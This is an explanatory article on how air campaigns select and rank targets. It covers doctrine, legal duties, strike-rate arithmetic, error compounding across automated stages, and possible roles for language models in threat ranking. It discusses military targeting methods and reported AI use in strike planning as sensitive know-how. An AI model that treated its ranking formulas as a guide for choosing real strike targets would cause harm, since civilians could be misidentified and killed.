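# Machine-Assisted Target Selection in Large Air Campaigns and the Use of Language Models to Rank Threats

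## How an air campaign chooses its targets

Targeting is the military process of choosing targets, ranking them by priority and matching a weapon or other response to each. In a large air campaign, most of this work happens at headquarters before any aircraft takes off. Intelligence analysts propose sites, operations officers and lawyers review them, and a commander approves a ranked list. Armed forces have kept target records in databases for decades. They now also use machine-learning software to find and rank candidates, and since 2024 that software has included language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and respond in text. The dispute over these tools is about how much checking staffs can do when they strike at a high rate, whether a language model can rank threats reliably, and who is responsible when a target on the list turns out to be a school.

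The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting doctrine, divides the targeting cycle (the press often calls it the kill chain) into six phases. The commander sets aims and guidance. Staffs develop and prioritise targets, then analyse which weapons or other means would work against them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results. In practice the phases overlap. Some details have changed since 2018, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the service's targeting manual has adopted updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions. The manual also now has requirements on civilian harm mitigation, meaning staff and procedures to foresee, reduce and investigate harm to civilians. NATO uses a very similar cycle, but the United States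 defines a target less broadly than its allies do and entered a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, for that reason.

### One site through the targeting cycle

Suppose the site is a fuel depot beside an enemy airfield, with a row of houses across the road.

The depot's record probably predates the war. Regional commands keep databases of possible targets for their contingency plans. In 2018 the authoritative American database was the Modernized Integrated Database, whose contents replicated continuously across hundreds of network nodes. An analyst opens an electronic target folder for the depot, a set of linked web pages with imagery, intelligence, planning notes and legal information. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of a folder whose evidence has to establish that a building is an insurgent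 weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Because many headquarters use the same record, an outdated entry can mislead all of them. A faulty entry in the US target database became an issue after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Analysts next work out what destroying the depot would achieve. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target matters only to the extent that it enables enemy activity the commander needs to affect. So analysts estimate how soon the loss of fuel would ground aircraft, how long repairs would take and how much fuel the enemy holds elsewhere. A big depot that is easy to hit may deserve low priority if reserves would keep the airfield running for months.

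Once the folder meets a minimum standard, the depot goes on a list of candidate targets, and two checks can follow. One of them, vetting, tests the intelligence, such as whether the site is still a fuel depot and whether it serves the airfield or the town. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. Vetting every target would tie up specialists needed for the risky cases, so a commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet those that analysts could easily have mischaracterised or that may also have a civilian use. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. NATO's cycle has a similar step called quality control, which *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) describes as an assessment of whether the supporting intelligence is accurate and current.

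In validation, a board or similar body checks whether attacking the depot would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. The board relies on the description it is given, so if that description is out of date, it can correctly reason that an active military fuel depot is lawful to attack and still approve a strike on a site that closed five years earlier.

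A validated depot goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Air, land and naval commanders nominate targets from these lists for a set period, and staff merge the nominations into a single prioritised list. When the list holds more targets than the force can engage, the staff draw a cut line where resources will probably run out. A depot above the line may still not be struck that day because a more urgent target appears, and crews may strike one below it.

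Specialists then calculate which weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage, using models that account for the target's size, shape and hardness. They also estimate the harm to the houses across the road. The joint force commander approves, amends or rejects the list, and units receive their orders. Before the attack, operators must confirm by sight or sensor that the object ahead is the validated target. For a fixed building, this check can succeed even when the target folder is wrong, because a crew can find the right building without knowing who is inside. After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the depot, the effect on the wider fuel system and any harm to civilians, and recommend another attack if they think it is needed. Their reports update the database.

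Sari sees the whole sequence as a series of political, operational, legal and evidential filters that narrow a pool of candidates. On this account, target selection is never a single decision, which complicates any later inquiry into who chose the depot and allows software to enter the process at many points.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The depot's path is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target early enough to put it in a plan. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staff find, or that come within reach, too late to include in the plan. It usually takes place within the current 24-hour period, and some decisions take only minutes.

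The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the steps of dynamic targeting as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a sensor detects what may be a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Operators establish its identity and exact position and keep it in view. In the "target" step, which can take the longest, they confirm that the launcher is a valid target, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and get approval. Then they attack and assess the result. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can do nearly all of this, and coordination and approval take much less time.

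Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building that analysts discover in the morning may need a decision that afternoon. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles.

Under the doctrine, the same general standard of diligence applies in both cases, but staff might not characterise a dynamic target in as much detail before the strike. A target counts as fully developed once the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. People have to judge how much intelligence that takes, and in dynamic targeting they do so under time pressure. For time-sensitive targets, which are fleeting or especially dangerous, a commander may also accept more risk. The Joint Chiefs' example is an attack on weapons of mass destruction during a major operation, where a quicker response may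 justify a higher risk to civilians and friendly forces.

### The no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm

The no-strike list records places and objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, including hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the war. Staff update it continuously. A protected site can become a lawful target, for example if enemy troops occupy a school, but the responsible commander has to request its removal from the list before anyone may authorise a strike on it. If the troops leave, attacking the school may again be unlawful. Checking the target database against the list will not catch a school that is recorded as a barracks in the database and missing from the list.

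When civilians or civilian buildings are near a target, trained and certified staff follow a repeatable procedure to estimate the casualties and damage that a given weapon would probably cause around it. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026) makes this collateral damage estimate part of the target development that individual units carry out. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow anyone to decide on a strike based on the estimate alone.

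The estimate for the depot covers the houses across the road. It is based on the target folder's description, so a low figure is not evidence that the target is actually a depot.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties that matter most here.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States reads the first condition broadly to include objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, wording that does not appear in the treaty definition.

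*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. The expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates, but the law sets no formula for comparing the two.

*Precaution* covers the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. The attacker must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

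As Sari points out, verification has to come before the proportionality assessment. The assessment presupposes a military objective, and a staff that has not verified the depot has no military advantage to weigh against the harm to the houses. Vetting is one optional way for a commander to meet the duty to verify, and a commander who skips it still has that duty. What the duty requires depends largely on what is "feasible", since a staff with a month can check things that a staff with ten minutes cannot.

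### What the software takes in and gives out

Four kinds of software recur in accounts of machine-assisted targeting.

| Kind | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Satellite images, video | Labels and positions of objects |
| Data fusion | Sensor feeds, phone data, intelligence records | One combined picture, or an alert when sources agree |
| Scoring model | Attributes of a person or place, such as movements and contacts | A score or a ranked list |
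| Language model | Reports, doctrine, typed questions, often images | Text, such as a summary, an answer or a recommendation |

Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, applies computer vision to video and satellite imagery. Lattice, from the American company Anduril, combines data from many sensors into a shared picture of an area. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references sources before it produces an alert, for instance by checking that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. Agreement between sources is evidence of where the phone is, but it does not establish that the address is a lawful target.

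Scoring models work by resemblance. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of software that marks a person as a possible target because data on their daily behaviour correlates with data on people already under suspicion. The method carries over any mistakes about who belonged in the original group, and it can pick out people who live like fighters for innocent reasons.

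Language models came to the field later. Blanchard and Bruun mention a chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, that an American start-up advertised as a tool for choosing a munition for a given target. A single product may combine several of these kinds of system. An example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting and battle-management software.

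According to Sari, armed forces already use such tools at every stage of target selection, but no existing system automates the whole process. Machines are very well suited to discovery, which means correlating large volumes of data, but judging the credibility of a piece of intelligence is harder to reduce to a procedure. Automation can therefore increase the number of candidate targets faster than the capacity to check them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage automation where possible but tell staff to resist the temptation to rely on it for targeting expertise.

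### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All the software described so far is decision support, which means that it gathers information, sorts it or makes recommendations, while a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American Phalanx gun, which ships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire without an operator's input. People still make part of the choice, because they set in advance the kind of target the weapon looks for.

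Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems in two ways. Autonomous weapons act only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision-support systems can work in any phase. The two also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile truck attacks it unless something stops the weapon. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

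Some equipment, such as the Patriot air-defence system, has both a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own.

The distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon also blurs when human approval becomes a formality. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can turn the human into a "passive approver". An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation lets through nearly every error, so the bus is in about as much danger as it would be from an autonomous weapon. Sari defines decision support by the presence of at least one layer of human decision between the output and the use of force. A system can meet that definition even if the layer consists of one click.

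The legal category still matters. An autonomous weapon is legally a weapon, so the rules on weapons apply to it. With decision support, an officer must approve the strike and can at least refuse. Safeguards for autonomous weapons include limits, set beforehand, on the type of target, the area and the duration of use. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue, the safeguard has to be the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output, which requires access to the evidence behind a recommendation and enough time to read it.

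## Why a high strike rate leaves little time to check

The time a staff can spend on each target depends on how many targets it has to clear and how many people it has. Armed forces announce running totals in most wars, so outsiders can estimate the pace. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, did this in the first week of the 2026 war with Iran. Its *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the United States and Israel together were hitting about 1,000 targets a day, more than in any other recent campaign by either country.

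The table sets Airwars' figures beside two American counts. Air Force Magazine (2003) gives the count for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the count for the US share of the 2026 campaign. The fact sheet comes from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, which called the operation Epic Fury.

| Campaign | Announced count | Average per day | Source |
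|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 150 targets in the opening strikes | – | Airwars |
| Iraq, 2003 | 19,898 aim points in six weeks or less | at least 470 | Air Force Magazine |
| Islamic State, first six months from 2014 | just over 3,000 targets | about 16 | Airwars |
| Gaza, to 1 November 2023 | 11,000 targets | 440 to 480 | Airwars |
| Lebanon, autumn 2024 | 12,500 targets in two months, 1,600 of them on the first day | about 200 | Airwars |
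| Yemen, 2025 (US) | over 1,000 targets in 52 days | just under 20 | Airwars |
| Iran, June 2025 (Israel) | 900 targets in 12 days | 75 | Airwars |
| Iran, 2026 (US only) | over 13,000 targets in 38 days | about 340 | CENTCOM |

The Gaza average is a range because Airwars divides by 23 days, while 7 October to 1 November is 25.

These rows are only roughly comparable. Airwars warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different counts with no standard ratio, since one target may take several strikes and one strike several bombs. In the first days of the 2026 war, Israel announced 5,000 bombs and 2,500 strikes, which Airwars estimates hit around 2,000 targets. Comparing Israeli bombs with American targets would therefore overstate Israel's share by a factor of two or more. The official numbers are also inconsistent. By 13 March, Israel had counted more than 7,600 strikes on Iran, according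 to the Long War Journal (2026). The Pentagon's combined total for both countries was over 15,000 targets by about the same date, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) puts the American part at roughly 6,000. That leaves some 9,000 targets for Israel, more than the number of strikes it reported.

The Iraq row needs the most caution because it counts aim points, the spots where bombs should land, and one airfield can have dozens. About 78 percent of the 2003 total went to supporting ground troops. Many of those aim points were on enemy units in the field, for which nobody prepares a target folder months ahead.

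The pace also varies widely within a campaign. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, working from a list that CENTCOM had kept for years. CENTCOM's total after 48 hours was just over 1,250, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the second day added only about 250. CSIS puts the pace after the tenth day at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original list was probably running out, while new targets took time to identify and validate.

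The strike total for the first day in 2026 does not establish that the staff needed software, because a staff can spend years compiling a target list that aircraft then strike in a day. Coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, calls the tempo of the first day in 2026 "unachievable by humans alone". Software may well have made that pace possible, but showing this requires evidence of how the staff worked.

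### Why the number of targets has grown

Guided bombs removed an old limit on how many targets an air force could strike. In 1991, laser-guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq. In 2003, 68 percent of the 29,199 munitions were guided, according to Government Executive's *Air force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003). StrategyPage, a defence news site, estimated in *Warplanes* (2003) that the coalition could fly at most 2,000 sorties a day in 2003, down from 3,000 in 1991, but destroyed far more targets per sortie.

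Cost limits the pace of strikes less once an attacker controls the sky. CSIS puts the cost of a Tomahawk or similar long-range missile at around $3.5 million. It puts the cost of a JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a satellite-guidance kit, at under $100,000. When Iran's air defences weakened, American aircraft could fly close enough to use the cheaper bombs.

An air force with a high strike rate can run out of targets before it runs out of bombs. Airwars cites the Israeli magazine *+972*, which reported that before October 2023 the Israeli Air Force ran out of targets of military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day. The Habsora system then let it find new ones much faster. On this account, the demand for targeting software came from both a shortage of targets and an excess of data.

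Militaries also collect more data than their analysts can review, because adding cameras does not add people to watch the recordings. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by academics, notes that the US Air Force worried as early as 2010 about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, describes how analysts at that time searched drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment.

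Enemy drones and missiles add to the workload. By CSIS's count, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day of the 2026 war. Russian launches against Ukraine have routinely reached 700 a day. Defenders have to track each incoming weapon, and to stop the next one, they also have to find where it came from.

GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites an early 2025 estimate by RUSI that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed in the war in Ukraine. Officials quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* said drones accounted for more than 80 percent of all enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives a daily number of targets. *Human vs. Machine* argues that there are now more targets than any operator can review, while the supply of operators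 is shrinking. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. This evidence applies mainly to drone pilots, who check a vehicle through a camera, and less to planners, who check a building by reading a file.

### When haste is justified

In 1991 Iraqi crews drove Scud missile launchers around the desert, fired and left. The CNA commentary recounts that a launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had located it. Project Ploughshares' *The AI-enhanced kill chain* cites a US officer, Mike Benitez, who wrote that in the early 1990s it was "crazy" to think aircraft could hit an emerging target in under ten minutes. A launcher that gets away can fire at a city the next night. Anyone who asks for an extra hour of checking in such a case has to consider the people the missile may kill.

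Supporters of speed can also point to the opening of the Iran campaign, but it is better evidence for hitting many targets at once than for vetting them quickly, because many of the first targets came from the long-standing list. Heinrichs, in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, finds that Iranian launch rates fell by about 90 percent within 100 hours and credits the American and Israeli strikes. CSIS records the same steep fall but offers additional explanations, including a breakdown in Iran's command and a decision to save missiles and launchers.

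Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. If so, analysts could spend the time they save on checking. But faster analysis does not help where slow approval is what holds up decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula recalls that early in the Afghan war the four-star head of CENTCOM had to approve every bomb. He says this policy limited decisions, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology.

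Buildings do not move, so a strike on one is seldom urgent. Some do become urgent, for instance when enemy commanders gather in one for an hour, or when a radar on the roof threatens that night's aircraft. Even then, analysts can often establish beforehand what the building is and who lives next door, so that they only need to check who is inside.

On 8 April General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign. Over 4,000 of these were dynamic, as LatestLY and Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) both reported. The split is only a rough guide to which targets could have waited, because some of the other two-thirds or so may have entered the plan only a day or two before the strike, and the dynamic third may include buildings as well as launchers. The same analysts also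 work on both groups. According to a Pentagon briefing transcript at Iran Watch, American forces carried out 200 dynamic strikes in one night, and staff who handle those have less time for the next day's fixed sites.

### Minutes per target

If a staff has to clear 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single officer who approves every target without a break has about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers on duty throughout (60 people on eight-hour shifts) provide 28,800 person-minutes, or about 29 per target.

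If vetting each target properly takes four person-hours, the same list needs 4,000 person-hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts in one day. Four person-hours would be enough to look at recent imagery, trace where the database entry came from and search for signs of civilian use.

Militaries prepare part of a real target list in advance. The same 20 reviewers could complete the 4,000 hours of review in 25 ordinary working days before the war. On the day of the strikes they would only need to check whether anything had changed, and 29 minutes may be enough for that. The figures therefore describe a limiting case, in which a staff receives its whole list at once, and not what happened in Iran on 28 February.

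These figures are closer to the later weeks of a campaign, when the prepared list is running out and staffs develop targets as they go. Checking 300 to 500 new targets a day, at four person-hours each, would take 150 to 250 full shifts daily. The dynamic targets alone averaged about 105 a day and would take about 50 shifts, which a large headquarters could staff if it chose to.

Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* mentions a US military goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, though a tactical decision need not be the approval of a strike. In October 2026, War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argued that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed. It proposes redesigning oversight, with allies agreeing in advance which judgements to leave to humans. The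 arithmetic supports the warning as long as the strike rate is fixed, but a commander can give reviewers more time without new technology by striking buildings more slowly while still striking launchers quickly.

### How an accurate detector produces a bad list

Computer vision can scan every building in a province. Most of those buildings are civilian, which affects the quality of the resulting target list more than people tend to expect.

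Take 10,000 sites, of which 500 are military. A detector finds 90 percent of the military sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

- Military sites flagged: 0.90 × 500 = 450
- Civilian sites flagged: 0.05 × 9,500 = 475
- Precision of the list: 450 ÷ (450 + 475) = 49 percent

More than half the sites the detector flagged as military are civilian, even though it classified almost 95 percent of the 10,000 sites correctly and its maker could honestly advertise that figure. This happens because the base rate, the share of military sites among everything the detector scans, is only 5 percent. With 9,500 civilian sites and 500 military ones, a small error rate on the civilian sites produces more flags than a high success rate on the military ones.

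The same detector's precision rises to 95 percent if analysts point it only at areas where half the sites are military, but drops to 15 percent where one site in a hundred is military.

The base rate also falls during a campaign. Once aircraft have destroyed 400 of the 500 military sites, a new scan would find 90 of the remaining 100 and again flag 475 civilian sites, unless someone had recorded the earlier false alarms. Only 16 percent of the new list would be correct, so a wide search produces its worst candidates when the pressure to find more targets is greatest.

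These rates are invented, but the example illustrates how much work human review takes. A real staff would not strike straight from such a list. At four person-hours per site, checking the 925 sites flagged in the first scan would take 3,700 person-hours, and about half of that time would be spent on sites that should never have been candidates.

### Two checks that read the same record

Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the false entries and keep all the true ones. The number of civilian sites on the list falls from 475 to about 48. If a second team also misses 10 percent of errors, and its misses are independent of the first team's, about 5 sites remain, or 1 percent of the original 475.

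This multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent. The general rule is:

> Chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did

If two teams each miss 10 percent of errors and their checks are independent, both will miss 1 percent of the errors (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If they consult the same database and all of the first team's misses come from stale entries in it, the second team will miss the same errors, and the joint miss rate will stay at 10 percent. If the second team has some evidence of its own and catches half of the errors the first team missed, the joint rate will be 5 percent.

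In the fuel depot example, the validation board, the estimate of civilian harm and the crew's confirmation of the target could all start from the same folder, so several signatures on a strike may amount to one check. An analyst who looks at last week's satellite image or searches the internet for the site's name adds more protection than another officer rereading the folder. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a preliminary American assessment of the Minab school strike points to outdated maps, a kind of error that rereading does not catch.

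Software can create the same dependence without its users seeing it. Two detectors trained on the same images may share blind spots, and a language model that summarises a folder repeats the errors in it. An officer who sees three tools give the same result may not know that all three drew on the same entry.

### From one stage to the next

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a joint project by Airwars and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, came out in July 2026. It follows a fictional strike through six stages, from sensor data to the assessment afterwards. First, software that scans satellite images flags twelve sites of unusual activity. Unmarked trucks come and go at one of them, a disused community centre, and the military starts tracking every phone that enters.

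A phone sends a text message that software translates as including the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the regional dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for treating someone as a member of the opposing army. The score is based on social media posts, online contacts, six phone calls and three trips near a base.

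Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review this evidence. They read machine translations of the posts, skip the rest and confirm the score. Commanders send a drone, whose software labels four people loading boxes as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst links the boxes to recent attacks and recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

If "launching soon" is a mistranslation, the error makes Christo look dangerous and also sets the three-minute limit that keeps anyone from discovering it. The posts that seem to corroborate the message were also machine-translated. By the time the drone arrives, the analyst expects to see weapons, and ordinary boxes look consistent with that.

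In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described the general pattern as a series of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. If five steps are each right 90 percent of the time, errors are independent and no step corrects an earlier one, all five will be right in only about 59 percent of cases. Khlaaf herself put baseline accuracy at between 30 and 60 percent, but did not tie that range to a particular system or test.

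The story is an illustration, so it gives no estimate of how often real chains fail. Its makers say armed forces already use the technologies in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. A real staff may have stronger safeguards than the fictional one, and a person at a later stage can correct an earlier mistake if they have separate evidence and time to use it. In Christo's case, that person would have been the translator, reading the original message.

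## How threats are ranked and what a language model can add

Christo's fictional risk score turned posts, phone calls and journeys into one number. Ranking software scores every entry on a list this way, and armed forces used the method long before language models existed. Air-defence specialists call it threat evaluation, and operators use it to decide which of several approaching aircraft to engage first.

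Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, divide the evidence into capability and intent. Capability is the power to do damage, which depends on factors such as a formation's size, weapons and distance from its possible targets. Intent is the will to do damage, which operators infer from heading, speed, altitude and radar emissions. Capability is fairly easy to assess, but judgements of intent are often very subjective. A report from DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, makes proximity a separate third group.

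These attributes suit aircraft better than buildings, which have no heading or speed. Staff would score a building on other things, such as how much it contributes to enemy operations and how soon its loss would matter, but the calculation can stay the same.

### Scores and weights

The simplest method is the weighted sum. Staff score each candidate on several attributes and give each attribute a weight according to how much it should count. They then multiply and add:

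> Priority = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

| Candidate | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

X scores higher with the first pair of weights and Y scores higher with the second, although neither has changed. If w is the first weight, their totals are equal when 8w + 3(1 − w) = 5w + 7(1 − w), which gives w = 4/7. Y therefore scores higher whenever the first weight is below about 0.57.

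Evidence can support or undermine the scores, but it cannot determine the weights. Suppose attribute 1 is danger to pilots and attribute 2 is danger to a port. Analysts can estimate both, but no measurement shows how much danger to the port should offset a given danger to the pilots. That depends on what the campaign is for, and in the targeting cycle the commander decides it, within limits that political leaders set. If a software supplier ships default weights and nobody changes them, the supplier has made the decision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which includes its rules on priorities, and that only the 2018 version is public.

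*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) is a British government guide for civil servants who compare policy options this way. Experts and interested parties meet in a workshop, agree on scores and weights, and record any disagreement they cannot resolve. They then change the weights to see whether the order holds. In the guide's worked example, raising the largest weight from 50 to 60 percent, with small cuts elsewhere, moves the second option ahead of the first by 83 to 82.5. With a margin that small, reasonable people could choose different weights and get a different order. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) similarly suggests keeping the weights adjustable for air defence and testing them in offline scenarios.

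The effect of a weight also depends on the scale it applies to. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, Y leads X by 5.9 to 5.75. The British method would rescale each attribute so that the best candidate gets 100 and the worst gets 0. With the same weights, X then leads by 55 to 45. A commander who approves "55 percent for attribute 1" without seeing the scale has therefore not yet decided which candidate ranks first.

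The guide's remedy is to weight each attribute by how much the difference between the best and worst candidates matters. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, but it should count for little in choosing between cars that are about equally safe. *Multi-Attribute Value Theory (MAVT)*, a page from the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, warns that methods that never ask people to trade one attribute against another are "prey to abuse", because users tend to assign weights by each attribute's general importance.

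### Doubt about identification

A high threat score is less meaningful if analysts are unsure what the object is. A simple correction multiplies the score by the probability that the identification is right. An object scored 9 and identified with 50 percent confidence comes to 4.5, while one scored 6 and identified with 90 percent confidence comes to 5.4, so the second ranks higher. The order reverses if confidence in the first identification rises above 60 percent.

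This multiplication gives a mistaken identification a value of zero, which ignores the harm of bombing the wrong building. How much to subtract for a mistake is another policy choice. If a mistake counts as a loss of 9 points, the first candidate scores 0 and the second scores 4.5.

Multiplying the threat score by the confidence also hides the reason for a middling result. A threat of 5.4 at 100 percent confidence, a threat of 6 at 90 percent and a threat of 9 at 60 percent all come to 5.4, although the last has a 40 percent chance of being something else. Staff need the score and the confidence in separate columns to see which entries need more checking.

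Confidence figures are useful only if about 90 of every 100 entries marked "90 percent" are correct. They also reflect only the doubts that someone has recorded. An entry that was correct ten years ago may still carry a high figure because nobody has checked it since.

### Priority and lawfulness

The threat evaluation that Roux and van Vuuren describe starts with aircraft that another system has already classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown, and treats them all as threats. A ranked target list similarly gives an order of attack for entries that are all assumed to be lawful targets. The calculation does not test that assumption, so a clinic listed in the database as a barracks is given the priority of a barracks.

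Better weights cannot correct that entry, and sorting can make it more dangerous. Suppose 100 entries all deserve a score of 5, but stale records add 3 points to ten of them. Only 10 percent of the list is wrong, but the wrong entries take the first ten places. Entries with scores that are too low move towards the bottom, where aircraft may never reach them. Real errors are less regular, but when some of them raise scores, the top of the list still tends to contain more than its share of errors. Accurate observations can also move a wrong entry up the list. If the formula gives points for signs of current use, daily traffic at the clinic makes the supposed barracks look active.

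Adding lawfulness as another attribute does not solve the problem, because in a weighted sum a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Suppose danger has a weight of 0.7 and lawfulness a weight of 0.3. An entry with 10 for danger and 0 for lawfulness scores 7.0 and outranks one with 5 for danger and 10 for lawfulness, which scores 6.5. Lawfulness therefore has to be a condition that an entry meets before anyone ranks it. Similarly, under the British guide, officials discard policy options that miss a minimum standard before they score the rest.

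A high rank also does not show that a strike would be proportionate. Rank is relative to the other entries, so the first item on a list of low-value targets may offer little military advantage.

### Jobs a language model could do

A language model could contribute to a ranking at several points. The jobs differ in how easily a person would notice a mistake.

| Job | What would count as success | How an error would show | Could a person trace the answer? |
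|---|---|---|---|
| Extract attributes from reports | The values match what a careful reader would record | A wrong value looks like any other until someone opens the report | Yes, if each value links to a sentence |
| Summarise a file | The summary keeps every fact that could change the decision | An omission leaves no mark | Only for what the summary includes |
| Flag contradictions | The model finds most real conflicts and raises few false alarms | False alarms show on inspection, but missed conflicts do not | Yes, by reading the two passages side by side |
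| Propose weights | The commander accepts them after seeing how they change the order | The order conflicts with the commander's guidance | The numbers are visible, but their origin may not be |
| Rank directly | Experts agree with the order, and irrelevant changes leave it alone | The order changes when someone shuffles the list | Not from the answer alone |
| Explain a ranking | Removing a stated reason changes the order | The order stays the same without the stated reason | The reasons are readable but may not be the causes |

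Extraction is the easiest of these to check. If a report describes a building as "no longer used for storage" and the model records "storage", a link to the original sentence lets an officer find the mistake in seconds. A link to a database entry is less useful because it does not show the entry's source.

Users may know little about how a system produced its output. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that integrated interfaces hide layers of processing and make it hard for operators to question where data came from. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who repeatedly clicked "accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target.

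A Pentagon official described to MIT Technology Review how a generative AI system could rank targets directly, according to Фокус's Russian-language summary, *Пентагон может использовать искусственный интеллект для выбора целей для атаки*. Staff would give the system a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritise them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would then check the result. The official offered this as an example and would not confirm or deny that it was current practice. The official also said the method would save time, but did not say how much of the saving would remain after the checking. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, prioritised targets by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

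A model could instead supply the inputs to a formal method. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models choose criteria, compare them in pairs to get weights, and then score the alternatives. The pairwise comparisons can be checked for consistency. If criterion A is three times as important as B, and B is twice as important as C, then A should be about six times as important as C. The method rejects a set of judgements that is too inconsistent.

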